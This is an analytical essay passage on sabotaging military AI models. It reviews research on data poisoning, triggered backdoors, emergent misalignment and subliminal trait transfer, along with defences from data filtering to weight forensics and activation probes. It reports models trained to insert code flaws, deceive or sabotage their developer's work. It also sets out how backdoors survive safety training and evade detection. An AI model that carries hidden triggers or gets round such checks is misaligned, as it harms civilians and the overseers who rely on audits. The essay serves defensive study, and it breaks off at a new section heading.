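No confirmed case shows how a sabotaged military model behaves once an army is using it, so the evidence about side effects comes from experiments. It bears on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the saboteur can foresee what the corrupted model will do, whether the model's owner can, and whether the harm will fall on civilians and military targets alike.

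A saboteur can foresee exactly how a corrupted model will behave and still cause indiscriminate harm. If they make every copy of a navigation model fail on a chosen date, the failure will affect ambulances as well as army lorries. Conversely, poisoned data might make a torpedo's guidance misbehave in a way nobody predicted, but the victims will still be military if its owner fires it only at warships far from other shipping.

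The saboteur knows what the poisoned data was meant to teach the model but seldom knows where the model is used, while the owner knows where it is used but doesn't know it was poisoned. Both may therefore fail to foresee a harm that would be obvious to someone with both pieces of information. A saboteur can still foresee a kind of harm without knowing who will be harmed. White argues in Articles of War that poisoning the data behind medical systems or humanitarian logistics creates risks that are "neither speculative nor remote".

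### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. In conversations unrelated to programming, it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training data. Emergent misalignment is the name for this spread from one narrow kind of bad example to harmful behaviour in general.

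The best-known figure for the effect is probably too high. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions selected for their interesting results, but 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. That is still a lot for a model fine-tuned only on bad code. A control experiment suggests that the apparent motive matters. When the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, the same flawed answers did not make the model broadly misaligned on the standard questions.

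A saboteur who only wants flaws in an enemy's software might therefore also produce a model that gives its users dangerous advice. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Subtly wrong answers, which a saboteur would prefer because they are harder to notice, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

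The effect does not appear in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both training runs. When they used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models they trained became misaligned. Part of that result is unsurprising, because the test included questions about safety and harm, which are close to the training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also found the effect in every case it tested, with four models and three narrow datasets.

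Stopping the training early often prevented misalignment. In five of the seven training runs where insecure code had caused misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier point at which the model had acquired at least 90 per cent of its habit of writing insecure code but showed no significant misalignment. But the owner decides how long to train, so a saboteur who has only planted data cannot know whether training will stop before or after the wider effect appears.

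Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a study that also records the original work's publication in Nature in January 2026, show how much the choice of model matters. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

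Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A behaviour that rises from 20 to 60 per cent scores 0.5, because it has worsened by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points. The average score was 0.565 for the most susceptible model, Ministral-3-14B, and 0.001 for the least susceptible, Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral also became less capable, which may explain part of its score, and Qwen may have scored low because the fine-tuning method had little effect on its unusual architecture. Size made no clear difference among these eight models, contrary to what Schreiber and Goldstein found, so a saboteur could not rely on size to predict the result.

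Even if a saboteur knew how misaligned a model would become, they could not predict from that what it would do. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the original eight questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of behaviour, most often deception.

The training examples do not have to be harmful. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned a model on 200 dry economics questions with left-leaning or right-leaning answers, and the political slant of its answers shifted on subjects far from economics. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 outdated American names. The model then took on a nineteenth-century manner when answering questions about other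 subjects. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

Another experiment from that paper used 90 questions whose answers matched the life of Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. Each answer was harmless by itself. All 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction, and the other 3,000 training examples were ordinary. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional misalignment*. Their models behaved normally without the formatting instruction, but with it they gave their name as Hitler in 31 per cent of answers, and 11 per cent of their answers to general questions were misaligned. The training data supplied the trigger and some biographical facts, and the models filled in the rest of the character. In an inductive backdoor, the model also works out the trigger by generalising instead of memorising it from the training data.

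A saboteur could use facts that no filter would remove to plant a hostile character in a model, but would have little control over the details. Someone who wants the model to misreport troop numbers has no obvious way to produce that behavior without the character's other behaviors.

### Triggers that fire on the wrong input

A trigger should protect everyone who never encounters it. That protection can fail if the trigger turns up by chance, or if the planted behaviour appears without it. For a model that handles N inputs, the expected number of unintended activations is

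N × [q × s + (1 − q) × u]

where q is the share of inputs that contain the trigger by accident, s is the attack success rate, and u is the rate of the planted behaviour without the trigger. Suppose that a model handles a million inputs, that ten of them contain the trigger by accident, and that s is 90 per cent. Those ten inputs produce about nine activations. If u is only 0.01 per cent, the other inputs produce about 100 more.

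The trigger must be rare to keep q close to zero. Hu and colleagues tied a backdoor to file paths containing a company's name, and it also worked on paths that the model had never seen. The company's suppliers, customers and lawyers could have such paths on their computers. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, which any user might match by accident.

The planted behaviour can also spread to inputs that resemble the trigger, and the saboteur may misjudge which inputs the model will treat as similar. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) planted a backdoor in a small classifier that detects malicious instructions. After training on 25 poisoned examples, the classifier labelled malicious text harmless if the text began with a citation of one technical standard. Citations of other standards in the same series had the same effect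 96 per cent of the time, but similar-looking citations from other organisations did so only 17 per cent of the time.

On a different base model, the same trigger produced a very different backdoor. The model had learned to respond to a common short word at the start of the citation. Openings that began with that word set off the backdoor 90 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for others. A backdoor meant to respond to an obscure reference would therefore have fired on many ordinary sentences. Lelle also tried a longer trigger made of everyday words. It was less reliable, at 79 per cent, but none of the other kinds of opening set off the backdoor. A saboteur who has only poisoned a dataset could not know which result to expect, because the owner chooses the base model.

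Sometimes the trigger is a general idea. The models in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) learned to put security flaws into code when there were signs that they were working alongside other AI agents. The researchers then tested them with five kinds of sign left out of the training data. A model trained on a wide range of signs inserted flaws in 97.6 per cent of these cases by one method of checking and 66 per cent by another. A model trained on a narrow range did so in 18.5 per cent. The first model was also trained on more data, so variety may not fully explain the difference. A saboteur might welcome such a broad trigger, but it could also put flaws into the code of civilian companies that use the model, since many of them run several agents together.

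Dubiński and colleagues found a similar spread in models trained on recipes. A fifth of the recipes were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a set of general questions. When the researchers changed the questions to mention the sea, 8.7 per cent of its answers about being bored on a fishing trip were misaligned, as were 4.3 per cent of its answers about making quick money in the maritime industry, though neither subject has much to do with cooking.

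Clean data from other users can also make a backdoor much stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) attached one user's name to 600 requests for a bird and answered them with the archaic names from the earlier experiment. A model trained only on these showed the nineteenth-century manner in 8.1 per cent of its general answers to that user. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with modern bird names, the rate for the first user rose to 71.9 per cent.

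They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the model predicts the old-fashioned manner from two features, each equal to 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent:

manner = a × (naming a bird) + b × (the user's name)

In the poisoned examples, the user's name and a request to name a bird always appear together, so any weights a (on the bird request) and b (on the name) that add up to 1 fit the data. Training on these examples alone tends to put most of the weight on the bird request, so the old-fashioned manner seldom appears when the user asks about something else. The clean examples contain bird requests answered without that manner, so a has to be 0 and b has to be 1, which makes the user's name the trigger. A saboteur who tested the poison by itself would have thought it nearly useless, but the owner's clean data would then have made it work.

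### Backdoors that stay silent

Together, the same experiments also give strong evidence that a backdoor can be precise, and they cover different teams, models and planted behaviours. The bird-name model rarely showed the old-fashioned manner to users with other names. In two repeats of the agent experiment, the models never inserted a flaw when working alone. Hu and colleagues saw no misfires on ordinary tasks. The models that called themselves Hitler showed nothing unusual without the formatting instruction.

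They have a statistical limit. If a behaviour has a true rate u, the chance of never seeing it in n independent trials is (1 − u)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

u ≈ 3 / n

If a model never misfires in 3,000 trials, its true misfire rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. That would be negligible for a weapon that fires twice a year, but not for a system that screens a million messages a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. The fishing-trip question shows that a behaviour can be absent from one set of questions but appear in another that differs by a few words.

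Matsuoka notes that someone other than the saboteur may discover a backdoor's trigger and use it long after the original sabotage. A state could build a backdoor with a trigger so precise that it never goes off by accident, and a criminal could still use it against hospitals.

### A small error rate and many civilians

Sabotage that only makes a model less accurate needs no trigger. Its effect on civilians depends on how many of them the system observes, as an invented example shows. A recogniser looks at 10,000 civilian vehicles and 100 military ones, and flags 95 of the military vehicles as targets. Sabotage then raises the share of civilian vehicles that it flags by mistake from 0.1 to 2 per cent:

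before: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 civilian vehicles; 10 / (10 + 95) ≈ 10 per cent of all flags

after: 10,000 × 0.02 = 200 civilian vehicles; 200 / (200 + 95) ≈ 68 per cent of all flags

After the sabotage, about two thirds of the flagged vehicles are civilian. The recogniser still classifies 98 per cent of vehicles correctly, down from 99.9 per cent, so the owner could easily mistake the drop for a minor fault. Whether anyone dies then depends largely on whether a crew checks each flagged vehicle by eye.

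Suppose instead that sabotage makes the recogniser miss military vehicles, so that it flags 40 of them rather than 95, while its false-alarm rate stays at 0.1 per cent. It still flags only ten civilian vehicles. Hiding one's own forces from an enemy's system is therefore much less dangerous to civilians than making the system flag vehicles indiscriminately. It can still put civilians at risk if the owner notices the misses and makes the recogniser more sensitive, which usually increases false alarms as well.

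### How corruption travels

A saboteur who corrupts one model may also affect others through shared base models, shared datasets and training on another model's output. Hershkovitz calls this a one-to-many risk. Defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune public models, and companies that run power stations, railways and factories reuse open image-recognition models. A poisoned language component shared by several government departments could misjudge visa applications, emergency alerts and signs of fraud. These examples are hypothetical, and Hershkovitz does not cite a case in which one corrupted model has done all this.

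Fine-tuning for a new purpose weakens some backdoors without removing them. *MetaBackdoor* describes a backdoor that made a coding model reveal its hidden instructions. After the model was retrained to sort news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The retrained model sorted 91.55 per cent of the articles correctly, almost the same as the 91.68 per cent for a model that had never contained a backdoor.

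When many systems share a base model, they can also fail together. If three independent systems each have a 1 per cent chance of failing during an emergency, the chance that all three fail is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one in a million

If copies of a model share a backdoor and the same circumstance triggers it in all of them, the chance that they all fail together could be close to 1 per cent. A hospital that keeps a second AI system as a backup gets little protection if both systems contain the same flaw. Matsuoka notes that the damage also depends on what each copy has permission to do. An agent that can delete both the files and their backups may make recovery impossible.

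Corrupted shared data can harm people who have no connection with the conflict, most clearly in medicine. In January 2025, Nature Medicine published a study by Alber and colleagues on false medical claims in the data that language models learn from. *Generative AI and health misinformation* reports that the study demonstrated that a saboteur can corrupt medical language models by manipulating their training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) inserted a single medical falsehood into a model and found that it affected other answers on the same topic.

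A false claim about a drug has no trigger, so it can affect any patient whose doctor consults the model about that drug. A saboteur who hoped to weaken an enemy's field hospitals could not keep the claim out of children's wards. The saboteur could foresee that patients would suffer, but not which ones. Such sabotage would be indiscriminate even if the model gave every false answer exactly as planned.

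A model can pass a trait to another model through training data that look completely clean. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) described this effect, and a version of the paper appeared in Nature in April 2026, according to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026). *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) explains the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chooses cats more often than before. The instruction seems to slightly change which digits the teacher picks, and learning to copy those digits also gives the student the preference.

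Clarke and colleagues used this route to pass on a backdoor. They instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the student answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt contained the name and never otherwise, even though the training data contained no German words.

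Researchers disagree about how reliable the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it fragile. In their experiments with open models, it appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computation because it trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4 per cent of answers when given the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9 per cent when given none.

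Early work also found, reassuringly, that a student had to start from the same base model as its teacher. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different families of models. Later studies have weakened both limits. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found the effect without LoRA, and between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) developed a form of poisoning that works regardless of which model writes the data and which trains on it. It can also plant behaviour that is triggered by a password. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned skills and backdoors can also pass between models this way. The effect still varies with the details of training, but it is no longer safe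 to assume that changing the base model stops it.

Images can also carry a backdoor from one model to another. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes a poisoned image generator whose pictures contained hidden triggers, and a second model that acquired the backdoor by training on them. Armies have a reason to generate artificial pictures of military vehicles because they lack labelled real ones.

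The saboteur cannot control who trains on a corrupted model's output, though corruption spreads more slowly this way than NotPetya did. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that research on subliminal learning deals with a single step from teacher to student. A backdoor might fade after two or three steps or survive many.

### Which kinds of sabotage can be aimed

How precisely a saboteur can target the harm depends mostly on whether they can test the finished model, who controls the trigger, and where copies of the model can go. The table gives a judgement for six kinds of sabotage, based on current evidence.

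| Kind of sabotage | Can the saboteur predict the behaviour? | Can the saboteur limit who is harmed? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with a model that one military unit uses, with a rare trigger | Mostly, if the saboteur can test the altered model first | Mostly, if the saboteur decides when and where the trigger appears |
| A backdoor with a rare trigger in a model that anyone can download | Mostly, until someone retrains the model | Partly; accidents should be rare, but others may learn the trigger |
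| A backdoor with a rare trigger, planted through public data | Partly; the range of inputs that set it off depends on a model the saboteur has not seen | Partly, for the same reasons |
| A backdoor that an ordinary circumstance sets off | Partly | Only if the circumstance seldom occurs outside the target |
| Bad examples without a deliberate trigger, such as insecure code | Poorly, since the effect may stay narrow or spread to unrelated subjects | No, if civilians use the model |
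| False claims or a general loss of accuracy in a shared model | Only that there will be more errors | No |

The method in the first row is close to ordinary sabotage, and the argument that sabotage cannot be aimed does not hold for it. But this method requires the most access. A saboteur with neither an insider nor a way into the owner's computers has to use one of the other methods, which are harder to aim.

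Conti's proposal to poison the data behind Chinese and Russian military AI belongs in the third row. The attack would be easier to target if it were triggered by a marking that American forces could put on and take off. The planted behaviour also matters, because a weapon that fails to recognise an American tank will usually hold its fire, whereas one that mistakes other things for American tanks may fire at a bus. Even with the safer design, the Americans would have to guess how a model they had never tested would respond to similar markings on civilian vehicles.

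## Whether the owner can find and remove the corruption

Sabotage is most likely to harm bystanders if the owner keeps using the model without noticing the fault. Much of the pessimism about noticing such faults comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They planted two kinds of backdoor in language models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt mentioned one year and inserted security flaws when it mentioned another. Others answered every question with a hostile phrase if the prompt contained a certain tag. They then gave the models the usual safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way.

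The backdoors survived adversarial training. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), notes that this training even made them harder to detect. It had taught the models to tell the real trigger from the testers' imitations. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had practised reasoning about how to deceive their trainers.

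Safety training was never designed to find backdoors, however, and an owner has other defences. The earliest of them comes before the model exists.

### Screening the data

The simplest filters discard text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns very low probability. They can catch strange strings of characters but not fluent sentences. AI agents can look for subtler signs. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) cites an experiment in which an agent with access to the fine-tuning data caught 56.2 per cent of malicious training runs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of benign ones.

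A filter for pretraining data can be useful without being perfect. If it removes a share c of the poisoned documents, a saboteur who needs n of them in the training data has to get

n / (1 − c)

documents as far as the filter. For the gibberish attack, which took about 250 documents, a filter that removed 99 per cent would raise the number to 25,000. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web pages, the saboteur would then have to try about 19 million pages instead of 190,000. False alarms cost little at this stage, because a developer who wrongly discards 1 per cent of honest web pages still has plenty.

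All this depends on the poisoned documents looking different from clean ones. The 90 harmless facts that gave a model Hitler's character would pass almost any filter, as would lists of numbers that carry a hidden trait. Tampering with the model itself leaves no trace in the training data, and most owners who download a finished model never see that data.

Those owners can at least check that they have received the right file. The developer publishes a digest, a short code computed from the weights, and the owner computes it again after downloading. Any change to the weights changes the code. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026), a study of backdoors planted by editing weights, recommends such checks along with signed records of how a model was built. Comparing digests takes little computation and almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses any corruption that was already in the model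 when the developer computed the digest.

### Testing behaviour

Good benchmark scores are weak evidence against a backdoor, because benchmarks use ordinary questions, which a backdoored model answers normally. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, an inexpensive language model planted backdoors in three small models. The attack success rate reached 99.2 per cent, yet the models' scores on standard tests stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original scores.

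Running more tests of the same kind hardly helps. If a share q of the test inputs happens to contain the trigger, the chance that at least one of n tests includes it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a trigger appears once in a million inputs, 10,000 tests have about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Even if they did, someone would have to recognise that single failure as more than a random error.

Weapons testing has the same weakness, but worse. Testers fire missiles in heat, dust and rain and against jamming because they know these occur in war. If the trigger is a marking the enemy first paints on its vehicles on the day of the attack, q is zero on the test range, and even a thousand successful firings would not reveal the backdoor. An army could meet every legal duty to test its weapons and still miss it. Ordinary testing is much better at finding corruption that needs no trigger, such as a general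 loss of accuracy or the broad misalignment that can follow training on insecure code, provided someone asks the right questions.

Testers can also search for triggers, which is easier when a backdoor responds to more than its exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that fragments of a trigger often set off the planted behaviour. In their smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. Similarly, *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* reports that some backdoors that looked precise on one kind of review misfired on film reviews, by 8.75 to 10.5 percentage points.

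A more ambitious approach is an audit, in which investigators look for hidden aims of any sort. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system used in its own training, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Most customers of a private model also lack that access.

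*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to sabotage. The researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to damage Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, while mostly behaving normally for everyone else. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with these three models and two clean ones. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs and classified all five correctly, which random guessing would achieve one time in 32. The auditor put the probability of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each clean model.

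Working alone, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had noticed incriminating behaviour in individual conversations with the other two, but overlooked it after averaging the results. The clean models made the task harder than usual because they misbehaved more than the Claude models Anthropic releases. In other respects the test was easy, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide and they also sabotaged programming work unconnected with Anthropic. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, have since built a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours that they do not admit to when asked, so that researchers can compare auditing tools on less cooperative models.

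### Examining the model's internals

A backdoor is in the weights whether or not its trigger is present, so an owner who has the weights may be able to find it without guessing the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on the tendency of models to memorise the poisoned examples they trained on. It gives the model an almost empty prompt and collects 510 outputs, many of which repeat training text. It then picks out fragments that recur and checks for three signs that a fragment is a trigger: the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, becomes more certain of its next words, and departs from its normal answer. Finally, the scanner adds the best candidates to ordinary questions to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

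Bulut's method checks a fine-tuned model without running it. A program compares the model's weights with those of the original and lists the words that the changes affect most. A language model then reads this one-page list with a description of what the fine-tuning was for, and looks for changes that the description does not explain. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, applied forensic checks to 22 model files.

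| Method | Corrupted models flagged | Clean models flagged | What the backdoor did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 36 of 41; 5 of 6 | 0 of 13 | Gave a fixed hostile reply; wrote insecure code |
| Reading weight changes (Bulut) | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 | Sent web requests to the wrong address |
| Forensic checks (Tanveer) | 5 of 5 | 17 of 17 | Various behaviours, planted by changing weights |

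Tanveer's checks labelled every clean model "suspicious", so that label did not help identify corrupted ones. They gave the stronger label, "backdoored", to four of the five corrupted models and none of the clean ones. The Microsoft study included only 13 clean models, too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 20 per cent, a test of 13 clean models would have about a 5 per cent chance of producing no false alarms.

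Bulut tested enough clean models to give a more reliable false-alarm rate, 2.2 per cent, but even that is high for screening models in bulk. If one downloaded model in 1,000 had a backdoor, the method would raise about 22 false alarms for every 1,000 models and find, on average, fewer than one real backdoor. An army examining a single model for its air defences could investigate a false alarm, but a public repository with a million models would have about 22,000 to investigate.

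The method also missed all 12 backdoors that altered a single character of an address and all 48 in adapters, the common add-on files that LoRA trains. A check that needs less compute did better. Bulut ran the original and the fine-tuned model on six ordinary tasks and listed the words that fine-tuning had made more likely. With this list, the language model caught 46 of the 47 backdoors in fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 in adapters. A backdoor can therefore leave traces in the probabilities of words the model does not write, even when its answers look normal. However, the owner needs a trustworthy copy of the original model to see these traces, and all the models in the main test had only 270 million parameters.

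Capable AI systems can sometimes spot a corrupted model directly from its weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that in all ten runs, OpenAI's Astra picked out a model that had been poisoned during training, but it could not tell what the poison did. Bulut describes another audit in which one AI system flagged only one of 103 unaltered public models. It gave no verdict on the other 102, so it did not confirm that they were clean.

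Most of these tests used fixed words as triggers. A capable saboteur might prefer a trigger defined by meaning, such as a subject or a type of situation, and the evidence on finding such triggers is discouraging. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the Microsoft scanner on a backdoor of this kind. Of 512 texts that the model produced without being asked a question, only one was related to the trigger, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The paper did not test the full scanner, but the scanner relies on leaked examples. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a planted behaviour to the kind of situation that triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the bad behaviour was. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains the poisoned model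 to describe its own trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also planted their backdoors by fine-tuning, whereas someone who poisons the public web has to do it through pretraining. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* examined models of 1 to 24 billion parameters with backdoors from pretraining that switched the language of the answer. The researchers identified the attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that responded to the trigger, and compared them with the heads that normally control the output language. They measured the overlap as

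heads in both groups ÷ heads in either group

and got values from 0.18 to 0.43. Two groups of ten heads with five in common would score 0.33. The backdoor was thus partly using machinery the model needs for ordinary work, which makes it harder to isolate and risky to cut out.

### Retraining and removal

The backdoors in Hu and colleagues' command-line agents survived further training on clean data, the obvious remedy for a suspect model. Matsuoka points to a specialised method that can work better, targeted latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb the model's internal signals until it misbehaves and then train it to behave well despite the disturbance. This improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, so the failures in *Sleeper Agents* do not mean that removal is hopeless.

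Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, take their inspiration from vaccination. They make several copies of the suspect model and plant a different backdoor in each, then train a matching copy on clean data alone. For each pair they compute the difference in weights,

Δᵢ = θᵢ(poisoned) − θᵢ(clean)

and look for the components that change in pair after pair. Those components presumably help to connect triggers with planted behaviour in general, including the one the owner is looking for. Li and Kim disable the most suspicious ones and repair the model with a little ordinary training.

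In their preliminary experiments on a model of 7 billion parameters, cruder repairs failed because the backdoor was spread over many layers. It survived when they undid the poisoned changes to the main processing blocks in fewer than 12 consecutive layers. Their method worked against backdoors that changed the tone of answers, caused needless refusals or inserted code. But the owner has to plant practice backdoors that resemble the real one closely enough to use the same components. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants one known backdoor and trains it away in the hope that the unknown one will go too, which also depends on backdoors in the same task being similar.

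*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a November article on a Russian security news site, describes this method and two newer ones. One of the newer methods finds the directions in an adapter's weights along which the backdoor acts and subtracts them, without retraining. It cut attack success from nearly 100 per cent to less than 10. The other works during training, so it can't help someone who receives a model that is already corrupt. It steers the planted behaviour into a separate block that the owner can switch off before using the model. In most tests on four families of models, it cut attack success from 100 per cent to between 0 and 10.

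Later that month, Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested whether such methods remove a backdoor or only silence it. Their own version of the subtraction method reduced attack success from 60.4 per cent to zero. They then trained the cleaned models on just five new poisoned examples. After one pass, attack success was back to between 91.7 and 100 per cent in models cleaned by most existing methods. A model that had never contained the backdoor would have stayed at zero after one pass, so the cleaned models must have retained part of it.

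After two passes, however, the model with no earlier backdoor also reached 100 per cent, so a saboteur who can get into the owner's training a second time hardly needs the first backdoor. Removal therefore gives little lasting protection if the saboteur still has access. Fu and Gao's improved method kept the rate at zero after one pass and at about 43 per cent after two, which would slow such a saboteur down.

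Other methods require resources or knowledge that a real owner may not have. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) cleans a suspect adapter but requires a trustworthy base model. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) works only if the owner already knows the trigger. An owner who knows the trigger could also block inputs that contain it while looking for a replacement model.

### Watching the model in use

If a backdoor gets through every earlier check, the owner may still catch it in action. Anthropic showed in April 2024 how easy this could be with the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers asked a model whether it was doing something dangerous, supplied the answer "yes" and then the answer "no", and recorded its activations (the internal signals that the weights produce) each time. The difference gives a direction d, and any later prompt x gets a score:

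d = a(yes) − a(no)

score(x) = a(x) · d

A simple detector, called a probe, gives each prompt a score, and a high score means that the model is about to misbehave. Building it required no knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, was above 99 per cent.

A probe with a score like that may still raise too many false alarms to manage. Suppose the owner sets the threshold so that the probe catches 99 per cent of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the owner will get about 10,000 false alarms for every triggered prompt the probe catches.

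The test may also have been too easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent, and Anthropic warned that the strong signal might be a by-product of how the team had planted the backdoors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that these models may be too simple a test. A probe that detects a backdoor also may not offer a way to stop it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by pushing the models' activations along a direction built from Anthropic's questions, but this worked no better than pushing them in random directions. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Disabling some of these features suppressed the planted response, but others had no effect on what the model did next.

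The owner can also check the suspect model against a second, reference model. *CleanGen* (2024) compares the probabilities the two models give each word, and replaces words that the suspect model rates as far more likely than the reference model does. The reference model can be weaker, and can even have its own backdoor as long as it is a different one, but that is hard to guarantee when so many models share a base model or a training set.

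When the model is an agent, its owner can inspect the commands it gives and ignore its reasons for giving them. Fu and Gao placed a filter between a model and the computer, and it blocked every harmful command in their tests, including commands disguised in six ways. This works when a harmful action is recognisable and someone can stop it in time. It is much less useful when the sabotage is a failure to act. If a backdoor makes an air-defence system ignore an incoming missile, the owner may not discover the backdoor until the missile hits.

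### Several imperfect checks together

Bullwinkel and colleagues offer their scanner as one layer among several, and the usual reply to all these failures is that a saboteur has to get past every check while the owner needs only one to succeed. If the checks fail independently, their miss rates multiply. The agent that inspected fine-tuning data missed 43.8 per cent of malicious runs, trigger reconstruction missed 12.2 per cent of the fixed-reply backdoors, and Bulut's reading of the weights missed 14.9 per cent:

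0.438 × 0.122 × 0.149 ≈ 0.008

If the three checks failed independently, fewer than one backdoor in 100 would get through all of them. But the checks probably do not fail independently, and their miss rates come from different models and different backdoors. If 20 per cent of real backdoors are undetectable by any current check, at least 20 per cent will get through, however many current checks the owner runs. None of the three checks was tested against a saboteur who knew the method and prepared for it, so the miss rate against a well-funded intelligence service is unknown, even leaving aside any mathematical limits on detection.

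The claim about cost is easier to defend. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, planting a backdoor took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74. Digests, data filters and a published scanner would make many such attacks fail, and an attacker with little money may give up. A state can afford to continue. If it has an insider or a copy of the model, it can run the published checks before the owner does. A saboteur who only poisons public data cannot do this, because the finished model does not yet exist.

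Checks are most useful against poisoned public data, which is the hardest kind of sabotage to aim. They are least useful against an insider who can test the model and choose a narrow trigger. The argument that sabotage may harm bystanders is weaker for an owner who runs all the checks, but few will. An army may screen a dataset, buy time on large computers to examine the weights and pay auditors to read transcripts. A small clinic that downloads a model trained on the same data will probably do none of these things, so its model could still be corrupted by the poison that the army found.

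## Whether good behaviour can be guaranteed

Even if every available check finds nothing, a model's owner cannot guarantee that it has no backdoors. Four kinds of assurance support more limited claims. Passed tests show how the model behaved on the inputs tested. A proved bound gives the number of poisoned examples that an answer can withstand. A verifiable record of training shows which data and code produced the weights. Control over people and machines limits who had the chance to interfere. All four address only interference, and a model can behave badly without it.

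### A limit on what tests can show

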